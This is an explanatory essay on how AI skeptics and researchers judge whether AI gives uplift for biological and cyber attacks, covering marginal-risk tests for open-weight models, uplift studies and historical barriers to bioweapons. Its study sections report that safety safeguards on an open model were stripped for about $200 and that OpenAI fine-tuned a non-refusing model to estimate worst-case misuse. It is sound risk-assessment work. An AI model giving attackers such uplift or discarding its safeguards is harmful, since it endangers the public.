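# How AI deflationists assess biological and cyber misuse risk

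## Who AI deflationists are and why misuse is a separate question

AI deflationists, whom most people call AI skeptics, deny that current AI systems have real minds or goals, or that they are as capable or transformative as their makers and many safety researchers say. Deflationists disagree about whether AI helps people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Some think the danger already exists, and others think it is mostly hype.

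### The terms of the dispute

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. It differs from an accident, which nobody wants, and from misalignment, in which the system acts against the intent of its developer or user. In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish misuse from misalignment by whether the user has bad intentions.

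Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have. Those other resources are the baseline, and an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows which baseline the experimenters chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 13 novices in 100 finish a task with a new chatbot, 12 with last year's chatbot, 10 with a web search and 2 with no help. The uplift is 11 percentage points over no help, 3 over the web search and 1 over the older chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor think trials like this, with real users in realistic conditions, are the only sure way to learn how useful a system is. They put little trust in exam scores, since a model that passes the bar exam may still be poor at practicing law.

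An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has released the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). The developer cannot recall it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own machines, so it can watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could abuse, and an exploit is working code that does so. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit. The offense-defense balance is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. A program that finds vulnerabilities is useful both to intruders and to engineers who want to fix the flaws first, so knowing how powerful it is isn't enough to tell which side it helps more.

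### What the deflationists deny

"Deflationism" is a term from philosophy. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the view that large language models, the text-trained programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have no mental states. The paper describes two arguments for this view. The first is that if a model solves a problem but fails on a slightly altered version, it probably lacked the ability it seemed to have. The second is that the way engineers trained a model can explain its output without mentioning beliefs or desires. Grzankowski and his colleagues think both arguments have force but neither is decisive. In its wider sense, the word also covers doubts about AI's abilities and social impact, so it includes people with quite different complaints.

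Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, who together wrote *The AI Con* (2025), go furthest among deflationists. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna is a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. "I don't think AI is a thing," Bender told GeekWire in 2025. She accepts that particular kinds of automation have their uses and thinks each should be judged separately. But she rejects the umbrella term, arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies (Bender 2026). She calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". She and Hanna also refuse to call a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word implies that something is perceiving.

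They treat AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, in the same way. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) described agents as text extruders that somebody has connected to other programs, and Bender said she thought superintelligence would never come. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of coding ability, but Hanna denied that such scores carry over to real-world work. Her claim is about performance, so someone could accept it and still believe that the model has a rich inner life, or reject it and agree with Bender about everything else.

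Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who teaches at New York University, make the narrower argument that language models are the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence. In a December 2024 post, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the models "wildly overrated" and complained that developers fix the particular mistakes critics publish but not the general weakness behind them. His list of weaknesses, which he first drew up in 2020, included causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, and he wrote that none had a robust solution. He does expect human-level AI, but not soon and not from language models alone.

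Part of that list is now out of date. In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) took for granted that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why it still cannot clear a dinner table. He told the audience that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026). According to Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His own company, AMI Labs, is betting on "world models", which predict the consequences of an action and can use those predictions to plan.

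Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, by contrast, is about society. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its economic effects to take decades. New methods have to be turned into products, people have to change their habits, and firms and laws have to adapt, and each of these steps can happen only so fast. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because the large gains came only after owners had redesigned their factories. For AI, they cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the impacts would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, and they were puzzled that a disappointing model release had persuaded people of their view.

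The labels fit some of these people better than others. Marcus calls himself one of the better-known AI skeptics. Bender and Hanna call themselves "AI hype busters" and, according to KQED, are proud of the title. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "skeptic", and their guide warns readers not to let the title fool them into thinking the two are skeptics. Others still call them that. A host of the Capitalisn't podcast introduced Narayanan as the skeptic she had searched hard to find, in the episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a December 2024 survey of the movement by Cognitive Resonance, presents the two as its moderate wing, with LeCun "adjacent" to it. Narayanan is a deflationist about the pace and scale of change but an enthusiast on most other counts. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil'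 author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, that generative AI is very useful to every knowledge worker and that he had used it to build his children about 50 apps.

### Why none of this settles misuse

Even if Bender and Hanna are right that a language model understands nothing and wants nothing, a person using one to plan an attack still has his own understanding and goals. He picks the target, decides what to ask the model for, judges the answer and acts on it.

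Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes an attacker who searches social media for employees of a large company, has a model write each of them a personal email, and uses the passwords he collects to get into their accounts. Reading public profiles and writing a persuasive email are not malicious in themselves. The harm comes from how the attacker combines these tasks, and the model has no information about that, so it cannot distinguish phishing from marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to argue about where defenses belong, but it also shows that a person can carry out a harmful plan using a tool that has no plans of its own.

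Nathalie Maréchal, the guest on Bender and Hanna's May 2026 episode, came close to the same point when she objected to comparing AI to nuclear weapons. She said that nobody talks as though the bombs had agency, that people decide how many to build and when to use them, and that with AI, too, the problem is people. This is a fair reply to someone who fears AI will pursue its own goals, but it does nothing to reassure someone who fears people will misuse it, since bombs are dangerous without having goals.

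A system without understanding may give bad advice, but one can measure the quality of its advice without first settling what understanding is. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". The models receive text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the mistake reveals little about what else they can do. An attacker cares how often a model's answers are right and whether he can tell the right ones from the wrong ones, not whether the model understands them.

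Reliability is therefore the more serious consideration, but the unreliability of language models is a reason for doubt about some kinds of misuse and hardly any reason for doubt about others. Someone who asks for an exploit can run the code, see that it fails and ask again. Someone who sends a thousand fraudulent emails can tolerate 990 failures. A novice in a laboratory who follows one wrong instruction may lose weeks and never find out which step went wrong.

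Marcus never found AI's unreliability reassuring. In his 2023 post *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he worried about "mediocre AI", which is flawed but has many users and growing access to the outside world. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, and that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. In a later reply to the journalist Casey Newton, he called it a familiar trap to think that a stupid or overrated AI cannot be dangerous.

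The "dead end" claim is even less relevant to misuse, because it concerns what language models will become, whereas an attacker uses the ones that exist. LeCun grants that these are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, an account of his appearance at the VivaTech conference. Coding is what an intruder would want help with. LeCun also stresses that the models are helpless in the physical world. That would matter more if the model had to do the lab work itself, but a human attacker can attempt it, though how skilled attackers are is a separate question. Marcus and LeCun share the "dead end" premise but disagree about misuse, which suggests that the premise doesn't settle the question. In the 2023 post Marcus cited LeCun with approval, calling language models an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence, and in the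 same post urged people to think harder about terrorists. LeCun dismissed such scenarios at VivaTech.

Slow adoption seems a more promising source of comfort, because if AI takes decades to change the economy, it may also take decades to change crime and terrorism. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised "AI as Normal Technology" as one of the wisest things he had read on the subject, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepted its argument about jobs but not its reassurances about cyberattacks and biological risks.

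Narayanan and Kapoor answered him later in 2026, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that their argument about labor markets rests on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse rests on the offense-defense balance and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption to ..." They had already written in their 2025 guide that the economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that one could coherently accept the first and reject the second.

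The concession is right. A hospital that wants to use AI must buy a product, train its staff, satisfy its regulators and answer for mistakes, but someone writing malicious software at home can skip all of that. Adoption statistics are also a poor guide to misuse, because a low average share of work hours spent using AI describes the typical worker, and the damage from misuse depends on a handful of unusually determined people.

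Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are currently under-defended. Their theory expects organizations like these to adopt new tools slowly. Although they do not spell it out, this also implies that slow diffusion makes the problem worse, at least for a while, if attackers can pick up a capability in a week and defenders need a budget cycle.

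The concession removes a reason for comfort, but it is not evidence that attackers are getting much out of AI. Like everyone else, criminals have habits and need time to learn new tools, and a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill that can't be downloaded.

### Doubters who are not deflationists

People can doubt a particular claim about AI and attacks without being deflationists. A microbiologist may think that a chatbot's laboratory advice leaves out what a beginner most needs. A security analyst may think that a company's account of an AI-run intrusion gives too little evidence. Neither needs an opinion on whether models understand language or when superintelligence will arrive, and either might think AI is the most important technology of the century. The catalogue in Cognitive Resonance, which runs from cognitive scientists to neo-Luddites, has no category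 for such people.

A specialist's doubt concerns one task, and a well-run experiment or a detailed incident log might soon remove it. A deflationist who cites that specialist gains support for the narrow claim about the task but almost none for the general view that AI is overblown. If the specialist later changed their mind, that would not refute Bender's views on meaning or LeCun's on how to reach human-level intelligence.

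## The marginal-risk test for open-weight models

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's skepticism about misuse comes from asking how much risk AI adds to what already exists. A chatbot's description of a dangerous virus is less alarming if an encyclopedia describes it too. In February 2024, the two of them and 23 co-authors turned this question into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). They designed it for open-weight models, which governments were then deciding whether to restrict.

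The test assesses an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Because "marginal" often means "small" in everyday English, some early readers thought the authors were calling open models safe. The authors replied that they meant only a comparison, and that they agreed the risks needed assessing. When they applied the test to sexual images of real people made without consent, they found a considerable marginal risk, because users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone.

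The test does not depend on deflationism. Someone who expects superintelligence next year can still ask how much risk a particular release adds, and OpenAI, which is not a deflationist company, has done so.

### Two cases, six steps

The steps come from threat modeling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack, how, and what defenses already exist. Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to one cyber case, automated vulnerability detection. For biology they only graded someone else's study, but their criticisms and some later work provide most of the material for a parallel case, in which an untrained person asks an open model for help obtaining a pandemic virus.

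**1. Identify the threat.** The analyst says who is attacking, by what means and with what resources. The attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or states in the cyber case, while the biological case concerns one person without training. "Cyber risk" is too vague to analyze because writing malware and finding software flaws are different threats, though Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump them together.

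**2. Estimate the existing risk.** In cybersecurity, attackers had an advantage long before language models, because they need only one working flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them. Well-resourced attackers also already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. In biology, the existing risk is the chance that a lone actor succeeds with textbooks, journals and a search engine, and there are few past cases from which to estimate it.

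The third step is to list the existing defenses. Software companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and they pay outsiders to report bugs. Defenses against bioterrorism include controls on materials and DNA synthesis equipment, as well as the partial immunity many people have to descendants of historical pandemic viruses.

**4. Evidence of marginal risk.** This is the first step that considers the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models. Dark-web sellers advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these used open models. The researchers also gave the same flawed code to ChatGPT and to Meta's open Llama 2, and both spotted the problem. Closing the model would not necessarily have helped, since a developer would struggle to tell engineers from intruders, just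 as it would struggle to tell marketers from phishers. For biological risk, the evidence has to show that the model helps an attacker more than a web search does, and that a lack of information was holding the attacker back.

**The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders can respond.** Engineers can use language models to extend fuzzing and explain what malware does, and they have better access to their own systems than intruders do. Biological defenses take longer to build. Making developers legally liable, as some propose, would do little to stop an attacker who already has the model.

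**6. Uncertainties and assumptions.** The cyber analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access than attackers to the best tools and will invest in using them, and that the offense-defense balance will not change dramatically as models improve. A biological analysis needs assumptions about how fast models will improve and how much relevant information is already online.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for automated vulnerability detection. Their conclusion applied to models of the Llama 2 generation, and it holds only as long as the assumptions in the sixth step remain true.

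They then graded seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four of the seven offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biological study was *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues. The cyber study was a 2023 policy paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues that discussed malware.

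| Step | Gopal and colleagues (biology) | Seger and colleagues (cyber) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear | Broad, with no clear attacker |
| Existing risk | Missing | Missing |
| Existing defenses | Partial | Partial |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Missing | Missing |
| Ease of defense | Missing | Partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Missing | Missing |

The grading is a little unfair because some of these studies were not designed to compare open models with anything. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an incomplete study may be sound but cannot on its own show that open models have made the world more dangerous. People were citing several of these studies as proof of that increased danger.

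### The MIT studies

Two of the most influential biological studies came from overlapping teams at MIT. In one of them, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) gave three groups of non-scientists an hour to ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and outlined how people acquire them. The team concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They acknowledged that this was a qualitative classroom exercise. Students could use search engines on their own devices, but no group worked with search alone, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added.

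Gopal and colleagues followed in October 2023 with a study of 17 participants, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology. The participants spent one to three hours asking two versions of Llama 2 about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus, and were told to play someone with obviously malicious intentions. The version with safeguards almost always refused, while the one without them almost always tried to answer. No participant learned enough to obtain the virus, though one came very close, and the model's false statements wasted a good deal of the participants' time. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well the developers had safeguarded the models.

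This second study compared only two versions of the same model. It is good evidence that safeguards work on a closed model and that users can remove them from an open one, in this case for about $200, but it provides no evidence that either version is more useful than a search engine.

Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary of the marginal-risk paper by the same authors, called the October study a "cautionary tale". By then RAND and OpenAI had run experiments with comparison groups that could use only the internet, and neither found that access to a language model made participants significantly better at finding the relevant information.

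The MIT teams had not shown that the chatbots of 2023 added anything, but their forecast about later models has held up better. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, a label it defines as giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was therefore no longer working on the assumption that "it's all on the internet anyway," although its decision to treat the model as High was not a measurement of the danger.

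### An audit of the citations

In November 2023 the LessWrong essay *Propaganda or Science* traced the biological citations in the policy paper by Seger and colleagues that Kapoor's team later graded for cyber risk. The essay applied two principles. The substitution principle requires evidence that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere. The blocker principle requires evidence that lack of this information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in something else, such as laboratory work, even a perfect tutor can remove only the other 0.1%.

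Nothing in the citation trail satisfied both. Some citations were background. Others led to statements by Anthropic, which had spent more than 150 hours testing its models with biosecurity experts but had published its conclusions without the data. The rest led mostly to the first MIT study, or to a paper that left open whether chatbots teach dangerous topics better than search engines do. The auditor pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had given money to many of the organizations involved, and suggested that the funder was either careless or getting the results it wanted.

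The complaint about evidence was right, and several commenters who worried about AI risk agreed with it. The funding claim was weaker, because a shared funder is a good reason to check the work, as the auditor did, but doesn't make the conclusions false. The essay also misdescribed its target as an argument for banning powerful open models. As a commenter noted, Seger and colleagues had written that they did not claim existing models were too risky. They wanted developers to assess the risks and be willing to withhold a model. Kevin Esvelt, senior author on both MIT studies, did call for withholding future weights.

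Readers also attacked the substitution principle itself. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one reader argued that small inconveniences deter people, so a model can increase risk even when a few hours of searching would turn up the same facts. Gopal and colleagues had made a similar argument in their own defense. The auditor had already answered that in a world that had just invented the search engine, the same argument would justify banning Google, so it proves too much unless someone measures how large the effect of convenience is.

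The substitution principle has since become harder to use in defense of open models. OpenAI now has a test built from laboratory protocols that its experts had used themselves and that are not available online, so a model that does well on it is not repeating a web page. In the statement that the auditor set aside as thin evidence, Anthropic had said the effects were probably small in 2023 but might become serious within two to three years. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent its "High" label within two years.

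### The NTIA's finding

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, to report on open-weight models. NTIA's 2024 report framed their risks in terms of marginal risk. Its *Public Safety* chapter said the marginal cyber risk was unclear and probably varied by type of attack, with phishing the most likely near-term problem. The chapter was less consistent on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said in one place that the difference between open models and other sources remained unclear, and in another that no current model, open or closed, offered any uplift over the internet. The footnote to the second statement gives a possible counterexample and no supporting study.

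"Unclear" was the better description of the marginal risk, and researchers still use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites Kapoor and colleagues for the point that nobody knows how much risk open models will add beyond that of closed models. The claim of no uplift was about the models of early 2024 and is now out of date. The NTIA had itself warned that models with much better multi-step reasoning might be different, and developers started releasing such models within a year. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

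### Small steps and a moving baseline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained person who attempts a biological attack succeeds 1 time in 10,000, and that a new open model raises this to 2 in 10,000. A critic can correctly say that the model doubled the risk, and the developer can correctly say that it raised the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Neither number is enough to judge the added harm, which also depends on how many people try and what happens when one succeeds. If 100 people try and a success kills a million, expected deaths rise from 10,000 to 20,000. If 100 people try to steal $1,000 each at the same odds, the expected loss rises from $10 to $20.

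No experiment could detect such a change directly. A researcher would need about 235,000 people in each group to tell 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The second MIT study had 17 people in total. Researchers therefore test easier tasks that stand in for the real one, and a finding of "no significant difference" on those tasks does not rule out important changes.

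The baseline can also change. Suppose five developers release open models one after another, and each model raises the attacker's chance of success by 20% compared with the one before.

| | Successes per 10,000 attempts | Rise over previous release | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 1.00 | | |
| First model | 1.20 | 20% | 20% |
| Second model | 1.44 | 20% | 44% |
| Third model | 1.73 | 20% | 73% |
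| Fourth model | 2.07 | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth model | 2.49 | 20% | 149% |

After five models, the risk is about 2.5 times its starting level, though each model's added risk looks marginal compared with the model before it. A rule against adding more than 25% to the risk of existing models would allow all five. If the 25% were measured from the starting level instead, the rule would block the second model.

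The increases need not compound like this. If laboratory skill is the bottleneck, the third and fourth models may add nothing. Defenders may also improve between releases. Later developers can fairly reply that once the first model is on thousands of hard drives, withholding a slightly better one protects hardly anybody. The drift is hard to stop because this is true for every developer after the first. A government that sets one rule for all five can take the total increase into account.

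### How developers have used the test

OpenAI used the test in August 2025 to help decide whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reasoned that an attacker would modify the model, so they modified it themselves first. They trained a version that no longer refused harmful requests, trained it further in biology and computer security, and assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. They compared this version with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

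In biology, the modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but it trailed o3 on all but one of the internal tests. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit to which several of the MIT authors belonged, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity it scored below o3 throughout, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

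This analysis is much better than any of the 2023 studies, but it depends on baselines that OpenAI chose. For the biological tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. This assumes attackers have full use of o3, so the comparison understates what gpt-oss adds for an attacker who can't get past o3's safeguards. Not giving the rival open models the same extra training had the opposite effect, because it made them look weaker and gpt-oss look like a bigger step.

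The same results look less comforting without a rival in the comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) notes that on one test of practical biological knowledge gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model, that other open models did about as well, and that the best models were within five points of estimated expert performance. So gpt-oss added little, partly because the others were already close to the experts. (This was a multiple-choice test. At finding the errors in laboratory protocols, the models still fell well short.)

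Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push capabilities to a dangerous level with no clear jump along the way, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In practice, that means setting a fixed ceiling on risk that no release may exceed, whatever competitors have already published.

The Chinese developer Z.AI has since adopted much of this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI. They recommend comparing each release with existing tools and closed models, which they say most evaluations still fail to do systematically. They also warn that small increases in risk compound across releases. Yet they recommend lighter testing for models well below the level of the best closed ones. This reintroduces the moving baseline,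 because a model that would have needed the fullest scrutiny in 2025 may count as well below the frontier in 2027. To guard against this, they propose fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and a periodic review of cumulative trends, but these safeguards depend heavily on enforcement.

Their example of good practice is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. The company cited dual-use risks, let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Endorsing this caution is a clear shift from the 2024 verdict that cyber risk was "low".

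Other developers do less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported that Meta had released its most advanced open models that year without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. No common standard required it to publish one. One company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another releases an equally capable one with hardly any testing. The released model then becomes part of the baseline for judging the first company's marginal risk.

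### Who has to prove what

Most of the remaining disagreement is over what to do when evidence is missing, so people can agree on every experiment and still disagree about policy. Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, saying that policymakers can consider intervening if researchers show that the marginal risk is significant. Özcan and colleagues put it on the developer, who they say should release weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

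Kapoor and colleagues concede that their six-step framework is incomplete as a guide to release decisions. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

Withholding a model also means forgoing its benefits. The auditor observed that the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, even a hundred such attacks might be worth accepting. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* replied that past attacks are a poor guide when the worst case is a pandemic. The commenter added that a model good enough to help cure cancer is probably good enough to help with a biological weapon, so the benefit and the danger would tend to arrive together. Another reader, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, guessed that AI had raised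 the risk of bioterrorism by perhaps 20% and called this unacceptable because the risk had been too high to begin with. That reasoning is sound even if the figure is a guess, because a small proportional increase in an enormous expected harm is still large.

Released weights cannot be recalled, which strengthens the case for caution, but only for some harms. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can release it a year later, losing a year's benefits, but one who wrongly releases a model cannot undo it. This difference hardly matters for phishing emails, because the damage is limited and email providers can adapt. In the case of pandemics, it is a strong reason to ask for evidence before release, even if most of the withheld models would have turned out harmless.

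Staged release is the usual compromise. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to offer a model through a closed service first, and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. This catches problems that appear while the developer still controls the model, but misses whatever people later learn to do with the weights through further training or better tools. If a model proves too dangerous after its weights are published, Tse and colleagues can only recommend shifting the response to defenses elsewhere.

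## Why skeptics think biological weapons stay hard to make

Skeptics mostly accept that chatbots can provide a lot of biological information, but they deny that a lack of information was what had been stopping bioterrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 post on their newsletter, that information about creating pathogens is readily available on the internet. The hard parts, in their view, are getting raw materials, growing cells in a laboratory without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result so that it does harm. On this view, a chatbot that makes information faster to find brings an attacker little closer to a weapon.

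They conceded that AI might help with the hard parts too, since it has some use in almost all knowledge work. Most of the dispute since then has been about how much it helps.

### What the weapons programs found hard

Much of the historical evidence comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who recorded oral histories of Cold War biological weapons programs. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs, as well as the one run by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In his review, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), the physician Amesh Adalja wrote that audiences at his lectures almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large attack if these weapons were so easy to make. He had never been satisfied with his own answer, and he found hers convincing.

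In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that people believe biological weapons are easy to make partly because they reason about them as if they were nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas many disease agents occur in nature. An analyst who looks only for a scarce material will therefore conclude that there are few obstacles to making a biological weapon.

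She argues that the obstacle is knowledge, but much of it is tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into writing. So it is slightly misleading to say that knowledge isn't the bottleneck, because the bottleneck is skill rather than published facts.

The clearest example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed the weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not make it work. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the original designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the local equipment, staff and conditions took three more years of experiments. Reaching production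 took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says tacit knowledge is more than a collection of laboratory tips that somebody could write down. Individuals have habits that they may not know they have, and that a colleague picks up only by working next to them for a long time. Teams know things that no single member knows, so the knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some of it lies in how an organization arranges its work. No individual can have all of this, which puts a lone attacker at a disadvantage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) had already argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that secrecy makes things worse, because people who are hiding from the police can't freely consult each other.

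To turn an agent made in a laboratory into a weapon, someone still has to produce enough of it, keep it stable, test it and deliver it, and each stage takes different skills. Both the American and the Soviet programs lost agents to contamination or failures partway through.

Aum Shinrikyo had money, followers and several years, but its attempts at an anthrax attack in 1993 failed. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used sarin, a chemical weapon, so it illustrates the difficulty of delivering a weapon but not of growing microbes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 survey of expert opinion, reports that the attack killed 14 people but might have killed hundreds or even thousands if the cult had released the sarin as it first planned.

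These histories are good evidence that written instructions were not enough for the people who had them, but weaker evidence about what a determined group could do today. They cover only a handful of programs, all older than modern biotechnology. Stepnogorsk did eventually produce a working weapon, so the need for tacit knowledge only delayed a state that could wait five years. Smaller attacks also need fewer stages. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh made hundreds of people in Oregon ill by contaminating salad bars with salmonella, and they had no weapons program.

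In response to the point about modern biotechnology, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says people have been claiming since the 1980s that new tools make expertise unnecessary, first with synthetic biology, then with DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and now with AI. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her view, each new tool brings problems that take new expertise to solve. This history is a fair reason to distrust the next such claim, though it can't prove the claim wrong.

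### The whole chain

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, including Kapoor, used this history to criticize AI research. They described a "biorisk chain" in which someone forms a malicious intention, develops it into an idea, turns the idea into biological data and the data into a living agent, grows and tests the agent, and releases it. The chatbot studies they reviewed covered access to information and planning, which come early in the chain. They knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at any later stage. They also cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that the later stages require.

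They concluded from this that the AI models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, and that researchers should study the whole chain instead of testing a model's knowledge of biology. They added that it "would be irresponsible" to read the paper as dismissing the danger.

The paper's recommendation has held up better than its conclusion. The evidence included OpenAI's statement that its o1 models could not replace hands-on laboratory skill and posed limited risk. By the time the paper appeared at a conference in June 2025, Anthropic had put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent a month later.

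### Advice that the user cannot check

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also has an argument specific to AI. She told The Economist for *Bio hazards* (2026) that a user who needs a model's help won't know when the help is bad. A novice would follow a protocol step that makes no sense, while an expert, who has less need of the protocol, would notice the mistake.

This argument is strong when a model is unreliable, but it weakens as models improve, and they are improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a procedure depends on 20 pieces of advice and that one bad piece ruins it. If each piece is right 90% of the time, all 20 will be right about 12% of the time. If each is right 99% of the time, that rises to about 82%, so a user who is no better at spotting errors rarely needs to spot them. Joe Torres, who co-authored a trial that put novices in a real laboratory, told The Economist that newer models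 seemed less prone than the ones he had tested to produce plausible but wrong genetic sequences.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even perfect instructions don't give the reader manual skill or tell him what is different about his water supply and equipment. A model can ask him about his equipment, but his answers may not help, since a beginner often doesn't know which details are important.

### Five stages with invented numbers

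Suppose that an attack has five stages and that an attacker has a 0.1 chance of getting through each one. His chance of getting through all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Now compare two AI models, one that makes him very good at a single stage and another that makes him slightly better at all five.

| | Successes per 100,000 attempts | Multiple of the original chance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 |
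| One stage rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| All five stages rise from 0.1 to 0.2 | 32 | 32 |

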